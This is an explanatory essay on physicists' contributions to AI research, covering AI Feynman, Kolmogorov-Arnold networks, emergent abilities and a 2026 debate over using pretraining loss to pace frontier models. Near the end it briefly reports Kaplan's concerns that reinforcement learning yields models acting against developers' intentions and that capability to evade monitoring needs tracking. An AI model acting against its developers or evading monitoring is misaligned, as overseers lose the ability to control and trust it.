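AI safety has no agreed measure of progress. Researchers disagree about which dangers matter most, and the systems they fear most do not exist yet. A newcomer can therefore choose the problem, the toy system on which to study it and the standard of success. Simplex's predictions about fractals were good science because they could have failed. But they tested a theory of prediction, so their success is little evidence about whether AI is under control. The same is true of the local learning coefficient.

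This makes it hard to say whether a physicist in AI safety is contributing or is a squatter in Noah Smith's sense. The same difficulty applies to the researchers who were there before them, who face no stricter test. Outsiders can check these programmes' claims about the inside of a network, as Ji and colleagues did with the billion-parameter estimates, but nobody can yet check whether such knowledge will keep a more capable system safe.

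## Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and the search for formulas

Tegmark's group at MIT has also worked on questions where it is easy to prove a newcomer wrong. One is symbolic regression, where a program succeeds if it finds the formula that generated a table of numbers. The group also proposed Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) as an alternative to the multilayer perceptron, the standard network design. Anybody can compare the two designs by training them on the same data, and other researchers published such a comparison within three months of the first KAN paper.

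### AI Feynman

Johannes Kepler spent four years and about 40 failed attempts on the orbit of Mars before he found that it was an ellipse. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, tried to automate this kind of search. Trying every formula in order of length is impractical because the number of formulas grows too fast. With 15 symbols for variables, constants and operations, there are about 580 billion strings of ten symbols.

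Their program therefore tries to shrink the problem before it searches. It looks for properties that formulas in physics often have, such as consistent units, symmetry and separability. A formula is separable if it splits into parts with no variables in common. Newton's law of gravitation shows how the program uses all three. The program receives a table that lists the force F between two bodies alongside nine other quantities: the gravitational constant G, the two masses, and three coordinates for each body. It has to find

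F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / ((x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + (y<sub>2</sub> − y<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + (z<sub>2</sub> − z<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>).

1. **Units.** Dividing F by Gm<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/x<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>, which is also a force, gives a pure number. A pure number can depend only on ratios, such as a = m<sub>2</sub>/m<sub>1</sub> and b = x<sub>2</sub>/x<sub>1</sub>. Dividing the other four coordinates by x<sub>1</sub> gives c, d, e and f, so six variables replace nine. The unknown formula is now a / ((b − 1)<sup>2</sup> + (c − d)<sup>2</sup> + (e − f)<sup>2</sup>).
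2. **Symmetry.** The program trains a neural network on the table so that it can estimate the force at points the table lacks. Adding the same amount to c and d leaves the estimate unchanged, so only their difference matters. The same is true of e and f. The program replaces the two pairs with g = c − d and h = e − f, which leaves four variables.
3. **Separability.** The network also shows that the effect of a is the same whatever the values of b, g and h. The program can therefore treat the formula as one function of a multiplied by another function of b, g and h, and solve each separately.
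4. **Fitting.** The first function is just a. The second becomes a simple polynomial when the program turns it upside down, (b − 1)<sup>2</sup> + g<sup>2</sup> + h<sup>2</sup>, and the program finds its coefficients by solving a set of linear equations.

If no polynomial fits one of the pieces, the program falls back on trying every formula, which is feasible once few variables remain.

Udrescu and Tegmark compared their program with Eureqa, commercial software they considered the best available. Each program had up to two hours of processor time per formula.

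| Formulas to find | AI Feynman | Eureqa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* | 100% | 71% |
| 20 harder equations from other physics textbooks | 90% | 15% |
| Formulas from another paper, mostly arbitrary combinations of functions | 66.7% | 48.9% |

The perfect score is the least informative result, because Udrescu and Tegmark tuned their program on those 100 equations. They chose the 20 harder ones after fixing every setting, so the second row is a proper test. The third row shows how much the program relies on the symmetries and separable parts common in physics equations. Arbitrary formulas usually lack these, and the program's advantage over Eureqa was much smaller on them.

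The program failed on two of the harder equations because it did not shrink them correctly. One gives the power that two orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves. The program missed that this formula was separable, so it would have needed about two years to find a string of 16 symbols by trial.

Noise was a more serious weakness for scientific use. The program still solved almost half of the 100 equations when Udrescu and Tegmark added random errors of 1 percent to the output, but the equations that needed the neural network were much more sensitive to errors. For example, the program needed a million data points to recover the law of gravitation, and it failed once the errors reached one part in 10,000. The input values were all exact, and Udrescu and Tegmark left tests on real measurements for later. They noted that genetic algorithms such as Eureqa's, which improve a population of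 formulas by mutation and selection, cope quite well with noise.

Other researchers kept the idea of simplifying first and looked for better ways to search afterwards. *Deep Generative Symbolic Regression* (2024) treats AI Feynman as a preparatory step that can be combined with any search method, because pieces with unknown numerical constants or no separable parts still need a stronger search method. In 2021 La Cava and others published SRBench, a shared benchmark that tested 14 algorithms on hundreds of datasets, according to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025). The same review describes a test of 12 methods on 28 cosmology datasets, in which most did poorly. In *Call for Action* (2025), Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues nearly doubled the number of methods in SRBench and asked the field to maintain it jointly, with common rules for tuning and computing time.

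### The theorem and the dispute about it

In AI Feynman the neural network is temporary. It helps to find the formula, and then the program discards it. KANs are an attempt to make the network itself readable. They take their name from a theorem that the Soviet mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from continuous functions of one variable and addition. In symbols, for n variables,

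f(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) = Σ<sub>q</sub> Φ<sub>q</sub>( Σ<sub>p</sub> φ<sub>q,p</sub>(x<sub>p</sub>) ),

where p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. For two variables, this means ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. Some functions need far fewer. The product of two positive numbers is xy = exp(ln x + ln y), which takes two logarithms, one addition and one exponential.

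Kolmogorov's theorem could help machine learning because functions of one variable are usually easy to learn. But the theorem guarantees only that its one-variable functions are continuous. They can be so jagged that they are fractal, and then no practical training method will find them. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio argued in 1989 that this makes the theorem irrelevant to neural networks. Věra Kůrková replied in 1991 that it is relevant, because a network only has to approximate the one-variable functions.

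Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, reopened the question, with Ziming Liu as first author and Tegmark as last. They accepted that the two-layer formula could be useless in practice, and proposed stacking more layers and making them as wide as necessary. They hoped that deeper networks would often have smooth functions where the two-layer version has jagged ones, and gave an example with four inputs:

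f = exp(½[sin π(x<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + x<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>) + sin π(x<sub>3</sub><sup>2</sup> + x<sub>4</sub><sup>2</sup>)]).

A three-layer KAN learned smooth curves for this function. A two-layer KAN with the theorem's 2n + 1 = 9 middle nodes learned wildly oscillating curves and made worse predictions.

The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a KAN will work, and on this point Girosi and Poggio's objection still stands. The theorem covers only the two-layer network, the version that failed in this example, and nobody has proved that deeper networks have smooth functions for the problems people care about. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes the design as inspired by the theorem rather than dictated by it.

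### How a KAN is built

A KAN replaces each adjustable weight of an MLP with an adjustable function of one variable. Its nodes only add, without the fixed nonlinear function that an MLP's units apply. If x<sub>i</sub> is the value at node i of one layer, the value at node j of the next is

x′<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> φ<sub>j,i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>).

Each φ is mainly a *spline*, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, usually cubic ones. The designer divides the input range into G intervals, called the grid. The curve is a weighted sum of G + 3 fixed bumps, each zero outside a few neighbouring intervals. Training adjusts the height of each bump. Liu and colleagues also add a fixed smooth function to every spline, which makes training easier.

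A KAN can grow during training in a way an MLP can't. After training a KAN with a coarse grid, a researcher can divide the intervals more finely, choose new bump heights that reproduce the old curves, and continue training. Liu and colleagues tried this on the function exp(sin πx + y<sup>2</sup>), using 1,000 training examples and a [2,5,1] KAN, which has two inputs, five middle nodes and one output. Its 15 connections have about 15G parameters in total. Each refinement lowered the error on the training examples. The error on new examples fell until G was about 50 and then rose. That is close to G = 67, where the network has about as many parameters as examples and can begin to fit quirks of the sample. Starting with a fine grid worked less well because training got stuck.

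This flexibility requires more parameters and more arithmetic. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) counted G + 6 parameters for each connection of a KAN with cubic splines, where G is the number of grid intervals. An MLP has one per connection. The small digit recogniser from the first section has 79,400 weights, while a KAN of the same shape with five grid intervals has about 873,000 parameters. The gap in arithmetic is larger still, because computing the bumps takes many steps. By Yu and colleagues' formula, each connection of such a KAN needs 262 operations, against two for an MLP. A KAN can therefore save parameters and arithmetic only if it needs far fewer connections.

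### From a trained network to a formula

Liu and colleagues use the same function, exp(sin πx + y<sup>2</sup>), to show how a person can read a formula off a trained KAN.

1. Train a [2,5,1] KAN with a penalty that discourages it from using many connections at once. Four of the five middle nodes turn out to contribute almost nothing.
2. Remove those nodes. The result is a [2,1,1] KAN, with only three curves.
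3. Look at the curves. The one for x resembles a sine wave, the one for y a parabola, and the one from the middle node to the output an exponential. The researcher replaces each spline with that function, and the software can suggest candidates. The software then fits four numbers to each curve, which shift and stretch the function horizontally and vertically.
4. Continue training those numbers alone. The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, a sign that the formula is right. The software prints exp(1.0y<sup>2</sup> + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

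The network sometimes finds a formula that a person would not have written. Einstein's rule for adding two velocities, with the speed of light set to 1, is (u + v)/(1 + uv). Building this from separate multiplications, additions and a division takes a KAN with five layers, but pruning left one with two. The explanation is an identity that physicists know well:

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(arctanh u + arctanh v).

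The method still needs somebody who can recognise the curves. Liu and colleagues report that its results also depend on the random starting point, which sometimes leaves a pruned network larger than necessary. On GeoBench, an automated benchmark for symbolic regression, KANs came second to last. Liu and colleagues replied that such benchmarks do not measure two strengths of KANs. A person can watch a KAN train and see what is going wrong, and a KAN can reveal the shape of a function that is not on the list of candidates, such as a Bessel function, which an ordinary search could not identify.

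Neither program had found a new law of physics by the time of these papers. Udrescu and Tegmark looked forward to the day when a computer would discover a useful, previously unknown formula. Liu and colleagues tested KANs on a table of mathematical properties of knots and recovered several known relationships, but wrote that they had "not discovered anything new yet".

### The claims about accuracy

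Google DeepMind had trained an MLP with about 300,000 parameters on the knot data to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that mathematicians use to classify knots. The MLP was right 78 percent of the time, while a KAN with about 200 parameters was right 81.6 percent.

Liu and colleagues claimed more generally that if a function has a smooth representation as a KAN, the error with cubic splines falls as G<sup>−4</sup>, however many inputs the function has. Doubling the number of intervals would then divide the error by 16. Sharma and Kaplan's theory, which attributes scaling to the dimension of the data, gives an exponent of 4/100 for a function of 100 independent inputs when the pieces are cubic, so doubling the parameters would reduce the error by less than 3 percent.

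Liu and colleagues tested the claim on five functions, one of them with 100 inputs. The KANs came close to the exponent of 4, while the MLPs soon stopped improving. But the researchers had picked functions that they already knew to have smooth representations. Even then, the average error of the [2,1,1] network fell only as about G<sup>−3</sup>. The median error, which was less affected by a few points with much larger errors, gave an exponent closer to 4. Liu and colleagues called their assumption a strong one and warned against expecting this scaling in every application.

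The result is therefore mathematically sound but narrow in scope. It resembles Roberts's argument about sparsity, which concludes that a simple description should exist but gives no method for finding it. It is unknown whether photographs or language have smooth representations of this kind, and Liu and colleagues listed this as an open question.

Liu and colleagues' own larger tests were less favourable to KANs. On handwritten digits, a KAN with 100 middle nodes and five grid intervals reached 98.2 percent accuracy, and an MLP of the same shape reached 97.9 percent. The KAN took 436 seconds to train and the MLP took 8. On 27 equations from the AI Feynman collection, the two designs did about equally well, and the researchers suspected that these formulas were too simple to show a difference.

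At reviewers' suggestion, they also tried harder differential equations, using the most common optimiser and without refining the grid. One was the Allen-Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates into distinct phases. After 1,000 training steps, the best KAN had an error of 0.0034 and the MLP 0.15, but the KAN had taken 2,801 seconds and the MLP 478. When they trained the MLP for ten times as many steps, it took 4,766 seconds and reached an error of 0.00039, almost nine times smaller than the KAN's.

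### Comparisons with matched budgets

Yu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore published the best-known independent test of KANs against MLPs in July 2024. They trained networks of both types in many sizes, then compared the best of each type at equal numbers of parameters and at equal numbers of arithmetic operations.

| Task | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard machine learning data | 8 | MLP ahead on 6, KAN on 1, and 1 about equal |
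| Images | 8 | MLP ahead on all |
| Audio | 2 | MLP ahead on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP ahead on 1, no clear winner on the other |
| Known formulas, equal parameters | 8 | KAN ahead on 7 |
| Known formulas, equal operations | 8 | KAN ahead on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about equal |

Yu and colleagues kept each network's best score on the test data, a flaw that inflates the scores of designs tried with many settings. This should have helped KANs, since the team tried more combinations of settings for them than for MLPs. The networks were also small, with at most two hidden layers outside the formula tasks, so the results are weak evidence about very large KANs.

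To find out why KANs did well on formulas, Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed nonlinear functions in MLPs with splines. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on all eight formulas, but the splines hardly helped them on images. The KANs' advantage on formulas therefore came from the splines, and putting them on connections instead of nodes seems to have added little.

Some algebra shows why the two designs are so close. Since each spline is a weighted sum of fixed bumps B<sub>m</sub>, the spline part of a KAN node's total is

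Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>m</sub> c<sub>i,m</sub> B<sub>m</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>).

With five intervals there are eight bumps. A researcher could pass every input through these eight fixed functions and then multiply the results by ordinary adjustable weights, the numbers c<sub>i,m</sub>. That is a layer of an MLP with the nonlinear step before the weighted sum, so Yu and colleagues called the KAN a special kind of MLP. Liu and colleagues conceded that this was a reasonable criticism, since either design can be rewritten as the other. A slide for *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs*, a follow-up by Wang, Siegel, Ziming Liu and colleagues, describes the two designs as "dual".

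Two designs that can represent the same functions may still learn them differently. MLPs tend to learn the slow variations in a function long before the rapid ones, and Liu and colleagues report that the follow-up found this bias to be weaker in KANs. A weaker bias would help with oscillating functions, on which KANs have done best, but would help less with tasks where the rapid variation is mostly noise.

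Yu and colleagues also re-examined the claim that KANs resist forgetting. A network that learns one task after another often loses the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues had trained a KAN on five peaks of a curve, one at a time, and it kept them all, because each bump affects only a small part of the curve. Yu and colleagues tried the same thing with handwritten digits in three groups. After the last group, KANs scored zero on the first two, while an MLP with about 400,000 parameters scored 74 and 65 percent. Liu and colleagues later described their own example as "somewhat trivial" and credited it to the local bumps instead of the KAN design. Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that KANs retained simple tasks with few inputs but remained prone to forgetting in image classification and language modelling.

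### Later comparisons, and where people use KANs

In August 2024 the group released *KAN 2.0*, which tailors the design more closely to science. It adds nodes that multiply as well as add, so a network no longer has to build every product out of squares or logarithms. It also adds a tool that converts a formula a scientist already knows into a KAN, which training can then correct or extend. These changes make KANs easier to use for finding formulas, but do not address the results on images and text.

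Comparisons from 2026 disagree about which design is better. *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports a mean squared error of 15 for a KAN that learned to cube numbers and 2,600 for an MLP. Cubic splines can reproduce a cube exactly, so this task suits a KAN especially well. The MLP's large error also suggests that it was badly trained, since a smooth curve in one variable is easy to fit.

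*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (November 2026) shows how much a KAN's advantage can depend on the MLP it is compared with. Skyrmions are stable, knot-like arrangements of a field, and the networks had to find the one with the lowest energy. A KAN beat an MLP with default settings by 9 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. Against an MLP with a different nonlinear function and its best learning rate, the gap shrank to less than 10<sup>−4</sup>, and which network was ahead depended on whether both were given the same number of passes through the data or the same amount of time. The study still recommends KANs as the safer default for this problem, because they were more likely to succeed for a given number of passes and did better with between about 400 and 10,000 parameters.

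Other applied studies found modest differences, some favoring KANs and others MLPs. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) reports that the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate, though the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that KANs had a medium-sized advantage in classifying data arranged in rows and columns. It recommends KANs where accuracy matters more than the amount of computation, and MLPs for devices that need quick answers.

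By 2026 KANs were used mainly in scientific computing. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes their use in discovering physical laws from data and solving differential equations. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* collects work on equations for the motion of matter in the universe, the response of floating structures, and memory hardware designed to run KANs. Most of these problems have few inputs and smooth answers, like those on which the first paper tested KANs.

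KANs remain experimental in language modelling. Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, replaced the MLP layers of a six-layer transformer with KANs. The model had 10 million parameters, tiny by current standards, but its KAN layers contained 884,736 learned functions. Looking at each curve for ten seconds would take more than 100 days without a break. Reading a formula off three curves is an achievement, but a person cannot do the same for a language model. Casper's objection to toy tasks applies here too.

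### Physics habits and weak baselines

Liu and colleagues narrowed their claims as the tests improved. In the abstract of their preprint, they wrote that KANs outperform MLPs in accuracy and interpretability, without limiting the claim to any kind of task. In the abstract in the conference listing, they restricted it to "small-scale AI + Science tasks". They still asked in their conference slides whether KANs were an alternative to today's AI, but they concede in their software documentation that their problems were smaller than typical machine learning tasks.

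The narrower claim has mostly held. KANs can be more accurate than ordinary MLPs of the same size on smooth functions with few inputs, and a person can sometimes turn a small one into an exact formula. The claim that they are more efficient has held up much better for parameters than for computing time, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged from the beginning that training was slow. KANs have so far failed as a general replacement for MLPs.

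Part of the overreach came from a physicist's expectation that most functions are smooth and built from a few simple parts. Liu and colleagues justified their optimism by writing that this is true of most functions "in science and daily life." AI Feynman relied on a similar assumption and did well because its inventors applied it to physics, where it is usually true. It is less obviously true of photographs. The assumption is useful, provided that researchers also test it on problems outside physics, as Udrescu and Tegmark did with arbitrary formulas.

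Weak baselines explain more of the trouble. A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat. Liu and colleagues did not compare KANs with an MLP that used splines, the one comparison that could separate the effect of the splines from the effect of the new architecture. They did try MLPs with different depths, widths, optimisers and learning rates on the function exp(sin πx + y<sup>2</sup>), and the best KAN still had an error about eight times smaller. For images, they included MLPs designed for fine detail.

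That omission is not peculiar to physics. Physics training includes proper controls, and AI Feynman had a better one than many machine learning papers because its test set was chosen after the program was finished. The 2026 comparison with cubes contained a cruder mistake than the KAN paper did. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that an uneven comparison could also make sparse autoencoders look better than they were. Whatever their training, researchers usually know their own method better than the ones they compare it with, and have more reason to tune it.

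## Whether lower loss means a more capable model

In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged the main gap in their argument, which was that they did not know whether a steadily falling loss would bring better results on useful tasks. They warned that smooth progress in the loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do, just as smooth growth in the whole economy gives no sign of the particular inventions behind it. They quoted "more is different", the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large systems behave in ways nobody could work out from the laws that govern their parts.

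A model can gain an ability with little change in its loss, because loss is an average over every token and few tokens test anything difficult. Suppose one token in a thousand is a digit that a model can predict reliably only by multiplying. If the model learns to multiply and raises the probability of the correct digit from 0.1 to 0.9, its loss on that token falls by 2.2 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.002. That drop would barely show on a graph of the loss, although anyone using the model for arithmetic would notice the improvement immediately.

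### Emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models perform at about chance and models above a certain size do much better. Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to such cases in 2022. If these cases are common, tests on small models are a poor guide to what larger models will do.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. For example, a task might require a ten-token answer and give credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, a model that gets each token right half the time gets 0.1 percent of answers right. At 80 percent per token it gets 11 percent right, and at 95 percent it gets 60 percent. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model with a 0.1 percent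 success rate will usually score zero on 100 questions.

This explains many of the jumps but not all, because some abilities still appear abruptly when researchers switch to a more gradual score. In Michaud's artificial task with 500 subtasks, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, so the choice of score cannot have caused the jump. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters in practice, since a computer program with one wrong token may not run at all.

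OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss and the share of a set of programming problems it would solve, but it could not predict all of the model's abilities. On a task that asks whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out, OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Why a falling loss does not fix a test score

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which a model's performance stops being predictable from its scale. They tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, the collection of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed its training compute at each step between the loss and the final mark.

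1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. The negative logarithm of that probability is its loss on the question.
2. The examiner ignores everything except the listed options and works out what share of their combined probability the correct one has.
3. The model's answer is the option with the largest share, and it scores 1 if that option is correct and 0 if not.

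On a benchmark of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the logarithm in step 1 was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. After step 2, this was true for only about 40 percent, and step 3 reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks followed the same pattern. Using a score that gives partial credit for being nearly right did not restore the correlations lost in step 2.

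A model with lower loss can do worse on a multiple-choice question if it gives a wrong option more probability than the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.04, which reduces the loss on that answer from 3.9 to 3.2 nats. But it has also learned that one wrong answer is a common misconception and gives that answer 0.06, so it gets the question wrong despite being better at predicting text.

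To forecast the score, a researcher would therefore also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers, which no scaling law for loss predicts. The study covers single questions and models of at most 13 billion parameters. Averaging over thousands of questions smooths out much of the noise, so a whole benchmark can follow a trend even when its individual questions do not.

### Predictable scaling in 18 tasks out of 46

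Loss does not reliably predict scores on whole benchmarks either. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found this in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* by reanalysing earlier experiments, mainly a study in which Samir Gadre and colleagues trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. In the best case, a simple transformation of the loss and the score puts all the models on a straight line, which a researcher can extend to predict the scores of larger models.

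Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, behaved this way. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups, according to whether the score fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, varied too much to fit a line, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

They found three things that can break the pattern even on a well-behaved task.

- **The text used to measure the loss.** Gadre's team had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a different collection. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, the two groups fell on the same line when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 looked much better than the others at the same loss.
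- **The task.** On CoQA, which consists of questions about a passage, the models trained on RedPajama improved sooner if the loss was measured on C4. Measuring it on code reversed the order.
- **Details of the test.** Ten of the tasks also appeared in another study, and three of them scaled differently there. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean line in the other study, which offered more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other study's trend disappeared because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

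The 39 percent figure describes only one set of models and tests. Lourie and colleagues also think better methods may make scaling easier to predict, much as training neural networks became routine. Gadre's team had reached a more optimistic conclusion from the same experiments by averaging over dozens of tasks, which gave a clearer trend. The two findings are compatible because a lower loss usually brings better average performance but is a poor guide to any one skill.

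### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and not one of the physicists covered here, proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure of how advanced their models are (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He argued that most of the techniques built around a language model only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, so progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI. He suggested that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

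He also published figures that companies normally keep secret. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. That prediction could fail, but "transformative" is so loose that failure would be hard to establish. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

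Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the curve in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

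People have offered two explanations for the bend. In a forum post in *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw attributes it to OpenAI's success in scaling up pretraining again after two years of failed attempts, which let it apply all the research it had accumulated. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, and recent models have trained on more code, so they may have improved more on this test than on text in general. This worry is reasonable, since changing the test text from web pages to code was enough to reverse a comparison in Lourie and colleagues' experiments.

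### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan (2026), whose 2020 scaling laws made loss the standard measure of progress, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

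| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The loss of o3 is almost the same as GPT-4o's, but its score is 22 points higher. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scores 10 points higher. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

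Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with low loss will have at least a certain level of ability, and reinforcement learning can add a great deal to it. Loss still matters in his data, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o and the model with the lowest loss on Anthropic's curve is the most capable one the company uses internally.

Kaplan's other objections are practical. A company could easily evade a limit by changing its training or evaluation so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), he said that Anthropic uses thousands of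 reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model receives rewards, and that there was evidence that flawed environments had contributed to recent incidents.

He would track three things besides loss, namely how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check the results. Pachocki had also proposed limits based on "other measurements," so the two men disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

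The capability score also has weaknesses. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers together, so not every model has to take every test. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Outsiders cannot check it, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. A ten-point gain also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in what a model can do. Still, a difference as large as the one between GPT-4o and o3 is unlikely to be only an artifact of the index.

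The two companies' loss curves are comparable only in shape, because each company measured loss in its own way.

### How fast models improve at the same loss

Kaplan's examples are a handful of models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated the size of the effect from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Because anyone can download these models' parameters, he could measure every model's loss on the same text, which was newer than their training data, and correct for differences between tokenizers.

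He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's public index from the pretrained model's loss and the finished model's release date. The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best score among open models rose by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast as overall progress, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent.

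If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it does, especially if companies facing a cap put all their effort into other methods. The release date in his formula also stands for everything that changed over those 18 months, so the estimate cannot separate the effects of reinforcement learning, better data and longer reasoning.

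Ivanov's data do weaken Ord's objection. He measured loss on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. He supports Kaplan's worry about cheating, giving the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model has an infinite loss on ordinary text, but could be extremely capable.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

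No law for reinforcement learning is as well tested as the ones for pretraining. The best evidence is indirect and comes from comparing dates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, sped up by 40 percent that October. OpenAI's loss was almost flat in those years. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

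In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but the general indices of ability showed no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation that METR researchers published on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and loss does not capture that difference because it scores each prediction without letting the model reason first. Sudden changes in loss and sudden changes in ability have not reliably occurred together.

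It is unclear how long the gains from reinforcement learning can continue. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the recent acceleration is a one-time effect. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of the compute, so companies could increase it quickly and cheaply. If it starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, a hundredfold increase only doubles the total, but the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining, it can grow no faster than a company's whole budget. The commenter estimated that the cumulative effect would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

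Computation at the time of use raises a similar question. A reasoning model can often do better by writing more before it answers, but the user pays for every token. Ord has argued that the cost per hour of some models is approaching that of a human worker, which would limit how far this approach could go. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view of recent progress. One reader suggested testing this by checking whether the cost of completing the tasks doubles faster than their length does.

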